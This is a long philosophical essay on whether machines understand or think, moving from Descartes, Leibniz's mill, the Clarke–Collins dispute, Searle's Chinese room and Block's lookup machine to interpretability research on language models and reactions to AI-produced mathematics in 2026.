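"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports that seven models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognize, produce or edit examples of the same concepts. In the paper's best example, a model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. Asked to fill a gap in a poem with that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

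The argument about exams is a good one, and it also applies to the language test, because a few hundred apt replies are only a sample. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* supports it with the point that a system may reach humanlike judgements through internal representations quite unlike ours. The experiment is less convincing as evidence that models fail in ways people never do, because teachers regularly meet students who can recite a definition but can't apply it. To show that people don't fail in the same way, the researchers would have needed to compare the models' errors with those of people who had learned the same definitions.

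The seven models came out in 2024 and early 2025, when METR's time horizon was still an hour or less, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026. Newer models may still produce potemkins, but finding out would take new tests. The 2025 results still support the narrower inference that Newman recommended for the wasp. When the model chose a word that didn't rhyme, it wasn't applying the definition it had just given. That doesn't tell us whether it applied the definition on other occasions, let alone whether it understood anything else.

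### What would the dullest person's day require?

Descartes's standard is both lower and higher than those of the modern tests. It is lower because even the dullest adult meets it, yet could not produce an architect's drawings or finish 27 hours of expert programming. A machine that failed every project in the Remote Labor Index might still pass the action test. This fits the common-sense reading of the test, which Pizzochero and Dellaferrera credit to Erion.

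The standard is higher because the machine may not choose its situations. A person of very modest abilities can spend a night in a stranger's house, find the bathroom in the dark, notice that the milk has gone off, calm a crying child and get everyone out if there is a fire. He may do some of this badly, but he doesn't need anyone to tell him that a new task has begun or which things in the room matter to it. A fair test would put a single machine through many such days, in places it hadn't trained in, with nobody steering it or stepping in when it got stuck. The test would have to include dealing with people as well as housework, since many of life's situations involve others.

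It isn't clear that a language model should have to take the whole test. Newman's rule was that the tester mustn't ask for anything the creature's anatomy forbids, and a model on a server has no hands. Similarly, a paralysed person who can only speak can still reason. One could test such a model on everyday tasks done through a screen, such as dealing with a landlord, rearranging a missed appointment or noticing that a message from the bank is a fraud. Descartes, however, was writing about machines with bodies like ours. Robots in 2025 could tidy some of the rooms in a stranger's house, but no one has published a trial that comes close to testing them in one at night.

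## If a machine answers as a person would, does it understand?

If a machine did get through that night in a stranger's house and answered everything people said to it, it would have reason by Descartes's tests. Leibniz thought a machine could in principle do everything a human body does, but he would still have denied that this one perceived anything. He thought looking inside it would show us why.

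### A walk through the mill

Leibniz, in *Monadology*, a short summary of his philosophy that he began in 1714, asked his readers to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives. His argument has five steps:

1. Suppose someone has built a machine whose structure makes it think.
2. We enlarge it, keeping its proportions, until a visitor can walk into it as if into a mill.
3. The visitor sees only what Leibniz called "parts that push one another".
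4. Nothing the visitor sees explains a perception.
5. So perception belongs to a simple substance, which has no parts, and not to a machine.

Leibniz used "perception" to mean any state, conscious or not, in which a single thing represents many things at once. He criticized Descartes's followers for ignoring perceptions that we don't notice, and he thought that even someone in a dreamless sleep has some. He thought the mill lacked these unnoticed perceptions too.

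The argument doesn't need the enlargement in step 2. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, quotes a 1702 draft of a letter to Bayle in which Leibniz imagined instead that our eyes could see the smallest parts of a body. He thought this would get us no further, because a mill differs from a finer machine only in degree.

The conclusion in step 5 needs more support, since a visitor may fail to recognize what he is looking at. Scholars disagree about what support Leibniz meant to give it. *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, by Paul Lodge, surveys three interpretations and adds a fourth. Duncan finds that Leibniz argued differently in different places. In the letter to Bayle, Leibniz relied on defining perception as the representation of many things in something simple. Traces in a brain might correspond to outside things, as a mirror image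 does to the things in front of it or a map does to a city, but they would not count as perception under this definition because a brain has parts. Duncan points out that a materialist has no reason to accept the definition.

In the *New Essays*, his reply to Locke, Leibniz held that God would not create a world with connections that no creature could understand. Since nobody can conceive how shapes and motions could combine to produce thought, he concluded that they don't naturally produce it.

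A few lines earlier, Leibniz had used the same reasoning about gravity. Nobody could conceive of a mechanism by which matter attracts other matter at a distance, so he concluded that matter has no such power. Newton, who disagreed, was right. Duncan adds, fairly, that allowing forces like gravity may not make the mind any easier to explain. But Leibniz's mistake shows how hard it is to tell something that can't be explained from something that nobody has explained yet.

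Step 4 has a simpler problem. Someone who walked into an enlarged copy of Pascal's adding machine would see wheels turning other wheels, but wouldn't recognize the addition without knowing which wheel stands for units and which for tens. A brain would be far harder to interpret. If we enlarged one until each nerve cell was the size of a football, it would be about a mile across, and a visitor who looked at each of its 86 billion cells for one second would need about 2,700 years to see them all.

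Leibniz could reply that the visitor can find the addition after all. Once the visitor knows what the wheels stand for, he can see why they give the right sum, but no set of labels would show him why any of this should feel like something. That reply is strong for feeling but weaker for understanding, if understanding a remark is at least partly a matter of doing the right things with it, because a visitor with the right labels might see the machine do them.

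### Can a whole do what none of its parts can?

Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and ally of Newton, also thought that nothing with parts could be conscious. Between 1706 and 1708 he argued about it in print with Anthony Collins, a wealthy free-thinker who had befriended the elderly Locke and took up his suggestion that matter might think. The dispute began after the scholar Henry Dodwell claimed that the soul is naturally mortal. Clarke answered Dodwell, Collins answered Clarke, and the correspondence ran to more than 400 pages.

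The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) quotes Clarke's main argument. Clarke imagined three hundred particles, each a mile from the next. Nobody would take them for a single conscious being. If we move them together until they touch, they are still just as distinct. Clarke concluded that either every particle is conscious by itself, in which case a brain contains many minds, or no arrangement of particles is conscious.

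Collins replied with the example of a rose. Its particles individually have no power to produce a sweet scent in us, but together they do. Barham and Keck, in *Does Matter Think?*, reprint a 1707 passage in which Collins described "a Power arising from Matter, without belonging to the Parts". He accused Clarke of arguing from ignorance, because Clarke had inferred that every power of matter is a sum of similar powers in its parts from the fact that he knew of no exceptions.

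To rule out such powers, Clarke divided all properties into three classes:

- **Real qualities of the thing itself**, such as size and motion. The whole has these only because its parts do. The height of a wall is the height of its bricks and mortar added up.
- **Effects in something else**, such as heat, taste and sound. Clarke put the scent of the rose here. It exists in the mind of whoever smells the flower, so the flower has gained nothing.
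- **Mere names for the effects of motion**, such as magnetism and gravity.

Clarke classed consciousness with size and motion because he considered it a real quality of whatever has it. If matter were conscious, he argued, its parts would have to be conscious too.

Clarke missed part of the example in his answer. Collins had referred to the rose's power to cause the scent, and that power does belong to the rose. The eye was his better example. However we divide a piece of matter, each part still has some size, but a small change to one part of an eye can end its power to help us see. That power must therefore depend on how the parts are organized. Clarke answered that the eye's power to see isn't a real quality.

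Attfield (1977), in *Clarke, Collins and Compounds*, shows that Clarke could keep his principle only by denying that the powers of living things exist. A horse can run, for example, but we can't explain this by saying that its nerves and muscles can run. Clarke also seems to have thought that the soul takes up space, and Collins pointed out that it should then be as divisible as matter.

But Collins also weakened his case by conceding that the powers of a whole are always of the same general kind as those of its parts. A round body has parts that aren't round, for instance, but they all have some shape. To fit consciousness into this scheme, he had to call it a kind of motion. Clarke answered that consciousness is nothing like motion, and Attfield thinks readers would have taken this as Collins's defeat. The philosopher Marleen Rozemond also thinks Clarke won, although the Stanford Encyclopedia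 of Philosophy offers a reading on which Collins conceded nothing.

Collins was right that a whole can have a property that none of its parts has, and chemists can now explain his example of the rose. Geraniol, one of the substances that give roses their scent, consists of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms. None of these atoms smells of roses, and geraniol's effect on the nose depends on how they are joined. This defeats Clarke's claim that matter could not possibly be conscious, but it doesn't show that matter is conscious, because nobody can yet explain consciousness from nerve cells as chemists can explain the scent from atoms.

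### Searle's Chinese room

While Leibniz's visitor only looked at the machinery, the American philosopher John Searle imagined doing the machine's work himself. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers believed that such a program literally understood the story, a position Searle called "strong AI".

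Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape and tell him which symbols to send back in response to others. The people outside call the writing they send in "stories" and "questions" and the symbols he sends back "answers", but he doesn't know this. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the stories either.

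Unlike Leibniz and Clarke, Searle had no objection to the idea that matter can think. He called brains machines and held that they think because of their physical powers. But he claimed that no computer understands anything merely by running a program.

Some of Searle's colleagues at Berkeley answered him much as Collins had answered Clarke. According to this "systems reply", the man is only part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle responded that the man could memorize everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that nothing in him would.

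Even if the man in Searle's Chinese room memorized all the rules and still didn't understand Chinese, it wouldn't follow that no system inside him understood it. A man's immune system distinguishes viruses he has never heard of, and that ability isn't his even though the system is inside him. Searle did consider whether the man might contain two subsystems, one for each language. He objected that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also accused his critics of begging the question, since their only reason for thinking that the system understood was that it gave good answers.

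The accusation is fair, but Searle also begs the question when he says the Chinese subsystem knows only about squiggles. He and his critics disagree about whether that is true of something that can answer any question about hamburgers.

The amount of work involved also makes the example hard to judge. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models tested in Turing's game, does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of its 405 billion numbers to produce one word or piece of a word. A man doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would need about 26,000 years. A thought experiment may ignore such limits, but we feel sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese because we picture a clerk with a rulebook, and that picture may mislead us about a process on this scale.

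### Turing on other people

Searle can report that he doesn't understand Chinese because he is the man in the room. Nobody can check another person's understanding this way. Turing had made this point in 1950 in his answer to Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. On this view, Turing wrote, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. He wrote that people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about this endlessly.

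Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss answers like these as "an easy contrivance" if the machine could keep them up.

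His reply works well against anyone who demands more certainty about machines than about people. But we have more reason to believe in other people's minds than in a machine's. Each of us knows that our own brain comes with a mind, and other people have brains of the same kind and origin, so we have evidence beyond their conversation. A language model learned to talk from human writing, so we would expect it to talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

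### A machine that looks up every reply

Even if we can't share a machine's point of view, we can try to find out how it produces its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour is intelligent only if the right kind of information processing produces it. On this view, two things could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent.

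To show this, he imagined a machine that works nothing out. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a later chapter, explains how programmers would prepare one for a one-hour Turing test. They might have it imitate a particular person, such as his Aunt Bubbles:

1. The programmers list every opening remark that the judge could type, including nonsense.
2. For each, they write one reply that Aunt Bubbles might give. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", it might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor."
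3. Under each reply, they list everything the judge could type next. They write a reply to each that suits the conversation so far, and continue until they have filled the hour.
4. During the test, the machine finds the judge's remark on the list, prints the reply stored under it and goes on to the next list.

Block's machine would do as well in the Turing test as Aunt Bubbles, the person it imitates. But Block says it has the intelligence of a jukebox, because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

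Nobody could build Block's machine, for the same reason that nobody could give Descartes's talking machine a prepared reply to every remark. Block accepts that his machine is only logically possible, but he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the ability to pass the Turing test. Under that definition, an unintelligent machine that passed would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Block could describe such a machine without contradicting himself, so the definition is wrong.

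*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a 2005 reply by the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, locates the machine's failure in its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. Its behaviour would indeed have gaps, since it couldn't, for instance, tell the judge the time when its makers wrote every reply beforehand. But a person in a room without a clock or a window couldn't tell the time either, and we wouldn't think him less intelligent for it. Block's explanation is better because it identifies what the machine lacks even when its answers are perfect.

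ELIZA, a real chatbot, looks much less clever once we know how it works. It searched each message for words on a ranked list, such as "father", and gave a stock response, swapping "me" and "you" where needed. In a 1991 contest, a judge told a similar program that it was trying to make things difficult for him, and added "aren't you?" The program turned the sentence round but left "aren't you?" at the end. Block, a referee at the contest, points out that the rule for swapping pronouns can't handle such endings.

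If Searle is right, no program is enough for understanding, so it makes no difference what kind a machine runs. Block's argument gives us a reason to examine how the machine produces its replies. A stored list of replies would count against it, and a better process might count in its favour, even if it differed from the one people use. Since a complete list is physically impossible, a machine that goes on conversing well about anything must be producing its replies some other way.

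### Parrots that predict words

Some critics have argued that language models gain little understanding by learning patterns in text. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then the other writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus, which has never come across a bear or a stick, has no useful answer.

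In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the complaint its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of its training text stochastically (according to how likely they are to go together), "without any reference to meaning". Unlike Descartes's parrots, which repeated words, these recombine them. Much of the paper dealt with practical dangers, such as large models' energy use, the prejudices in their training text, and readers who mistake fluent output for something that somebody meant.

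Part of the charge is that a model's words have no connection with the world. In *The Human and the Mechanical*, Giannakidou and Mari (2024) used Searle's room to develop this point. If someone tells me that it's raining, I can look out of the window. They argued that ChatGPT had no such relation to reality, so it couldn't form beliefs, not even false ones. This was a reasonable claim about a system that had learned only from text. But many models now also take in pictures and can look things up, so they can check whether it's raining.

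Searle answered that a camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. But the nerves from our eyes send the brain only electrical pulses, so his answer can't be enough to show that a machine doesn't understand. Giannakidou and Mari also argue that a machine can't think because it is inanimate by definition, which makes any evidence about what the machine does irrelevant.

The other part of the charge is that the models only predict the next word. That fairly describes the first and longest stage of their training, but not how they make the prediction. A student whose teacher marks only the final answers may memorize them or may learn the subject. A model can make some predictions by remembering which words often occur together, and better ones by working out what the text is about. To find out which a model does, someone has to look inside it.

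Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn against the opposite mistake of inferring a mind from fluent language. Until recently, only people could talk at length about almost anything, so fluent talk was good practical evidence of a mind. Now that language models can do it too, it no longer is. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind humanlike text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that some of the abilities people attribute to the models may be real, and recommend judging each ability separately.

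### What researchers have found inside

A model's developers can read every number in it, which is better access than anyone has to a living brain. But as with the wheels in the mill, they can learn little from the numbers until they know what they stand for. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that appear when the text concerns a particular thing, such as Texas. They then suppress a feature or replace it with another to see whether the output changes. Without this step, they couldn't tell whether the model uses the feature or merely contains it.

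In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Working out the answer, Austin, requires identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital. Features for Texas did become active, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorized association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin", this change shouldn't have produced that answer. But the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both memorization and two-step reasoning.

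Another experiment tested whether the model plans ahead. The model had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of that line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. So although the model produces one word at a time, it can choose earlier words to prepare for a later one.

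The researchers also examined how the model added 36 and 59. Some features estimated the approximate size of the answer. Others found its last digit, apparently from a memorized fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. This is partly a lookup table, but very different from Block's. A hundred entries cover the last digits of any two numbers, whereas a list of all the sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000.

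When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the carry-the-one method that children learn at school. The word "parrot" describes this explanation better than it describes the addition. People can also be unaware of how they do something, as Vaucanson's pipers were.

These experiments show that a language model can take intermediate steps and plan ahead, but not that it usually does. The researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also traced the steps in a simplified substitute for the model, although they tested their findings on the model itself.

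Accurate predictions can also come from rules of thumb. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a small network, of the type language models use, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions very well. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its output. If the network had been relying on Newton's law of gravity, the formula should have been close to that law. Instead, the formulas made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another, so the network had learned to predict orbits without learning the law that explains them.

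### Understanding without feeling

If understanding a subject means representing the things it concerns internally and using those representations to reach suitable answers in new cases, then experiments like these can show whether a model understands a particular subject. They suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and that the orbit network had not grasped gravity. A single model may understand some subjects and not others.

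Searle would not have accepted this definition. The man in his room could carry out the Texas step by hand without learning that it concerned Texas. But if that is enough to rule out understanding, nothing we could discover about a program would count as evidence that it understands. His argument also gives no reason to expect a program to answer badly, since he assumed from the start that the answers were perfect.

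Consciousness is harder to investigate, because these researchers still find only parts pushing one another. A pattern that stands for Texas might exist without anything being aware of Texas. Leibniz would have compared such a pattern to an image in a mirror.

Lindsey's October 2025 study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, comes closer to the question. He inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the pattern and named the concept about 20% of the time. In some of these cases, it reported the pattern before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words. This is evidence that some of what a model writes about itself depends on its internal state, and not only on what people have written about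 theirs. But it doesn't show that the model is aware of that state, since a fuel gauge also reports what is inside a car without the car being aware of it.

Neuroscientists can look for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness because they study people, who they already believe are conscious and who can report what they notice. Researchers don't know whether to believe such reports from a language model, so they would need a theory of which processes produce consciousness. The existing theories disagree much as Searle and his critics did. Some require only the right organization, which a computer could have, while others require the physical workings of a living brain.

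## Why is a skill often called mechanical once a machine has it?

A pocket calculator does sums faster than any person, but few people take this as a sign that it thinks. This was less settled when Pascal built his adding machine. His sister, Gilberte Périer, wrote in her biography of him that people considered it something new in nature to turn a science that lies wholly in the mind into a machine. In the notes that became the *Pensées*, Pascal wrote that the machine's effects come nearer to thought than anything animals do, but that, unlike animals, it does nothing to suggest it has a will.

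When a machine acquired a mental skill, Pascal named something else it lacked, the will. People have done this so often since that AI researchers call it the AI effect. Once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as intelligence. But Pascal can't have picked the will in order to keep people special, since he thought animals had one too.

### Who should do the sums?

The wheels of Pascal's machine turned only one way, so it couldn't subtract directly. He got round this with complements, which replace each digit by what it lacks of nine. To take 318 from 725, the user does the following:

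1. Enter the complement of 725, which is 274.
2. Add 318. The wheels now stand at 592.
3. Read the complement of that number, 407, in a second row of figures.

Pascal's machine can subtract by adding because 999 − ((999 − a) + b) = a − b. The user doesn't need to know that, and Pascal promised buyers that the most ignorant person would get as much from the machine as the most experienced.

To build a machine that could multiply, Leibniz used drums with nine teeth of increasing length. Setting a digit slides a small wheel along a drum until the wheel meets that many teeth, so one turn of the crank adds the entire number. To multiply 365 by 124, the user turns the crank four times, shifts the carriage one place, turns the crank twice, shifts the carriage again and turns the crank once, which takes seven turns instead of 124 additions. Leibniz wrote in 1685 that it was unworthy of excellent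 men "to lose hours like slaves" over calculations that anyone could do with the machine.

Leibniz found calculation tedious, but he did not mean that it took no thought. He hoped to invent a symbolic language in which philosophers could settle their disputes by saying "Let us calculate". His machine never carried digits reliably, and the historian Matthew Jones's *Reckoning with Matter* (2016) shows how much he depended on the skill of a Paris clockmaker called Ollivier.

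In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions for the revolutionary government. He borrowed the division of labour from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight calculators worked out starting values. Another sixty to eighty people filled in the tables, and most of them knew only how to add and subtract.

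They could do this because of the method of differences, which a formula that Charles Babbage liked to use illustrates:

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The second difference is always 2. To continue the table, a worker adds 2 to 8 to get 10, then adds 10 to 61 to get 71, without squaring anything. Logarithms don't have constant differences, but a formula that does can approximate them closely enough over a short stretch.

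Babbage reported in 1832 that the workers who knew the least arithmetic usually made the fewest mistakes. He had already set out to replace such workers with a machine, his Difference Engine, and in 1822 he described such work as "one of the lowest operations of human intellect". He never finished a full-sized engine. The Swedes Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard completed one of their own design in 1853.

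Lorraine Daston argues in *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994) that calculation lost its association with intelligence when it passed from scholars to poorly educated workers. That happened half a century before a machine could do their job, so the timing counts against the idea that machines lower a skill's standing. In this case, people called the skill mechanical because of who was doing it.

Some people described the machine as thinking instead of calling the skill mechanical. Lady Byron, Ada Lovelace's mother, saw a working section of Babbage's engine in 1833 and called it "the thinking machine". Babbage later wrote of teaching his Analytical Engine to foresee when it would have to carry a digit. Simon Schaffer, in *Babbage's Intelligence* (1994), is suspicious of such talk because it credited the engine and its designer but left out the machinists who made the parts.

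### A line that moves both ways

In *The Defecating Duck*, Riskin argues that automata kept changing where people drew the line between the living and the mechanical, because their view of what was essential to life depended on what machines could reproduce. Her best example for this section is Vaucanson's donkey-powered loom, which changed how much intelligence people thought weaving required.

Riskin's account is better than a simple story of retreat because it allows ideas about machines to change too. La Mettrie looked at much the same automata as everyone else and concluded that machines could think, not that people's skills were mindless. But Riskin's theory is hard to test because it fits equally well whether a skill loses standing or a machine gains it.

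Turing suggested a psychological explanation in a 1952 radio discussion with Jefferson and two others, which Abramson quotes. As soon as we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, Turing said, we regard what it does as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". He thought this might tempt someone to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand.

Turing was talking about brains, so his remark applies to people too. If seeing the causes of a thing's behavior were enough to show that it isn't thinking, a complete neuroscience would prove that nobody thinks. Some mechanisms do count against a machine, such as the stored replies in Block's example. But anyone who dismisses a machine after looking inside it has to say what about its mechanism counts against thinking.

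### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He guessed that a program that good would need general intelligence, and that if someone asked it for a game, it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

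IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in February 1996 and a match in May 1997. After the 1996 match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. In 1997 the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

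Kasparov also changed his mind. In 1996 he wrote that he could sense a new kind of intelligence across the table. By 2010 he thought Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

Hofstadter deserves some credit for admitting that his prediction had failed. He had published a definite claim that strong chess would bring general intelligence with it. His mistake was to assume that a machine with great skill at chess would also be able to hold a conversation. Strong players could generally do both because only people played chess and nearly all people can talk, but Deep Blue played chess without being able to converse.

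John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, blamed the researchers. He had hoped AI would learn about thought from chess as biologists had learned genetics from fruit flies. In 1997 he complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies.

### Mathematicians and the 722 manuscripts

For a while mathematics seemed to be the next skill that machines would not acquire. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, recalls that language models used to be strangely bad at it and that people gloated. As late as February 2026, Howlett, in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported on ten research problems that experts had set for AI systems and concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians".

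On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The papers cover 372 problems. By OpenAI's count, repeated in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model completely solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%.

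One paper concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a certain strip, and the model proved that none lies in the outer quarter of it. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, as saying that if a human had done this, it would be "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. Six weeks later, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI, Claude, proved the hypothesis itself.

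Many of the first reactions broke with the old pattern. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) relays a survey by The Verge in which more than three dozen mathematicians used words like "surreal" and "unprecedented". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed comments, Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband, Aaronson (2026), includes her messages about the model's proof. She found its central construction new and bizarre, "some alien craziness", and the paper horribly written.

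Few people would describe donkey-work this way, which is what Turing's explanation would predict. Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human, so nobody could see the causes that, once visible, make a skill look mechanical.

Other responses fit the pattern more closely. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, noticed people on social media claiming that the problems solved in their fields weren't so important after all. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, which "was always the residue of the work rather than its product". Willison (2026) quotes a June article about the mathematician Terence Tao, who foresaw large collaborations in which people would do the creative parts and AI most of the "technical grunt work".

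That is de Prony's division of labour again, with AI in place of the people who could only add and subtract. The forecast was reasonable in June, but it doesn't fit what happened in October very well, because devising a new construction for a proof is more like the work of de Prony's mathematicians, who chose the formulas.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) denied that the release advanced mathematics at all, called for a science that "centers human understanding", and said that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Aaronson replied by imagining the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had told him to prove his strange identities. The reply is funny and mostly fair, but the association was objecting to how a company treats a profession, and one can share that objection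 and still think the proofs took intelligence.

The same goes for the many mathematicians who said that the real goal is understanding. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), greeted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with "Amazing!" and added that he keeps telling students that mathematics isn't a race to be first to prove something by "button pressing". That is a claim about what mathematics is for, and a person might value a proof only for what it teaches people and still believe that whatever found it was thinking.

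### Did the critics move, or did the old test fail?

Perhaps critics change the standard whenever a machine reaches it because they want to keep something for human beings alone. Or perhaps each success shows that the old test measured less than people had thought, as Hofstadter decided about chess. Each explanation can be true of different critics, so it helps to know what evidence would distinguish them.

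Simple probability gives one check. Let M mean that a system thinks and S that it succeeds at some task. Then

P(M) = P(S) × P(M | S) + P(not S) × P(M | not S).

Suppose someone thinks a language model has a 20% chance of being able to think and a 50% chance of learning to do research mathematics. If its failure at mathematics would lower her estimate that it can think to 10%, its success must raise that estimate to 30%, because the two must average 20%. So people who took the models' bad arithmetic as proof that they couldn't think should now count their success at mathematics as some evidence that they can.

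She may lower her estimate again if she learns how the machine did it, but then she has to say what she learned. That is difficult for the October papers. Marcus (2026) pointed out in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had said almost nothing about its procedure. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of automatic proof-checking that works only in mathematics. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Until OpenAI releases more, neither its critics nor its admirers can show whether the method was shallow.

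Another useful question is whether critics would apply the new standard to people. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on the originality of the zeta-function proof, since the proof's paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods work together. But Sauer mentions a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and reuse them constantly. A standard that doesn't count combining known methods as thinking would also exclude a good deal of human mathematics.

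The appeal to understanding is stronger here. Collas takes it from William Thurston, the 1982 Fields medalist, who argued in 1994 that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. So nobody invented this standard to keep language models out. But mathematicians didn't always live by it. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, admits that they made heroes of colleagues for their technical skill and the number of their papers. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, wrote that the release felt like the end of an era in which solving problems distinguished a mathematician.

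The best way to avoid moving the standard is to fix it beforehand, as Descartes did in 1637. A machine that is good at only one thing fails his action test, so people who discounted Deep Blue because it could only play chess were applying a 360-year-old rule rather than a new one. But a critic who accepted his language test and dropped it only when language models began to converse well has changed the standard.

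First Proof, the challenge that Howlett reported on, also set its terms in advance. According to Harvard FAS, for the second round in June the organizers chose problems that mathematicians had already solved in up to eight pages, gave the AI systems 24 hours, ran every query themselves and kept the referees anonymous. This is a sound test of ability. The organizers didn't commit to any conclusion about minds if a system passed, so nobody could fairly accuse them of changing one afterwards.

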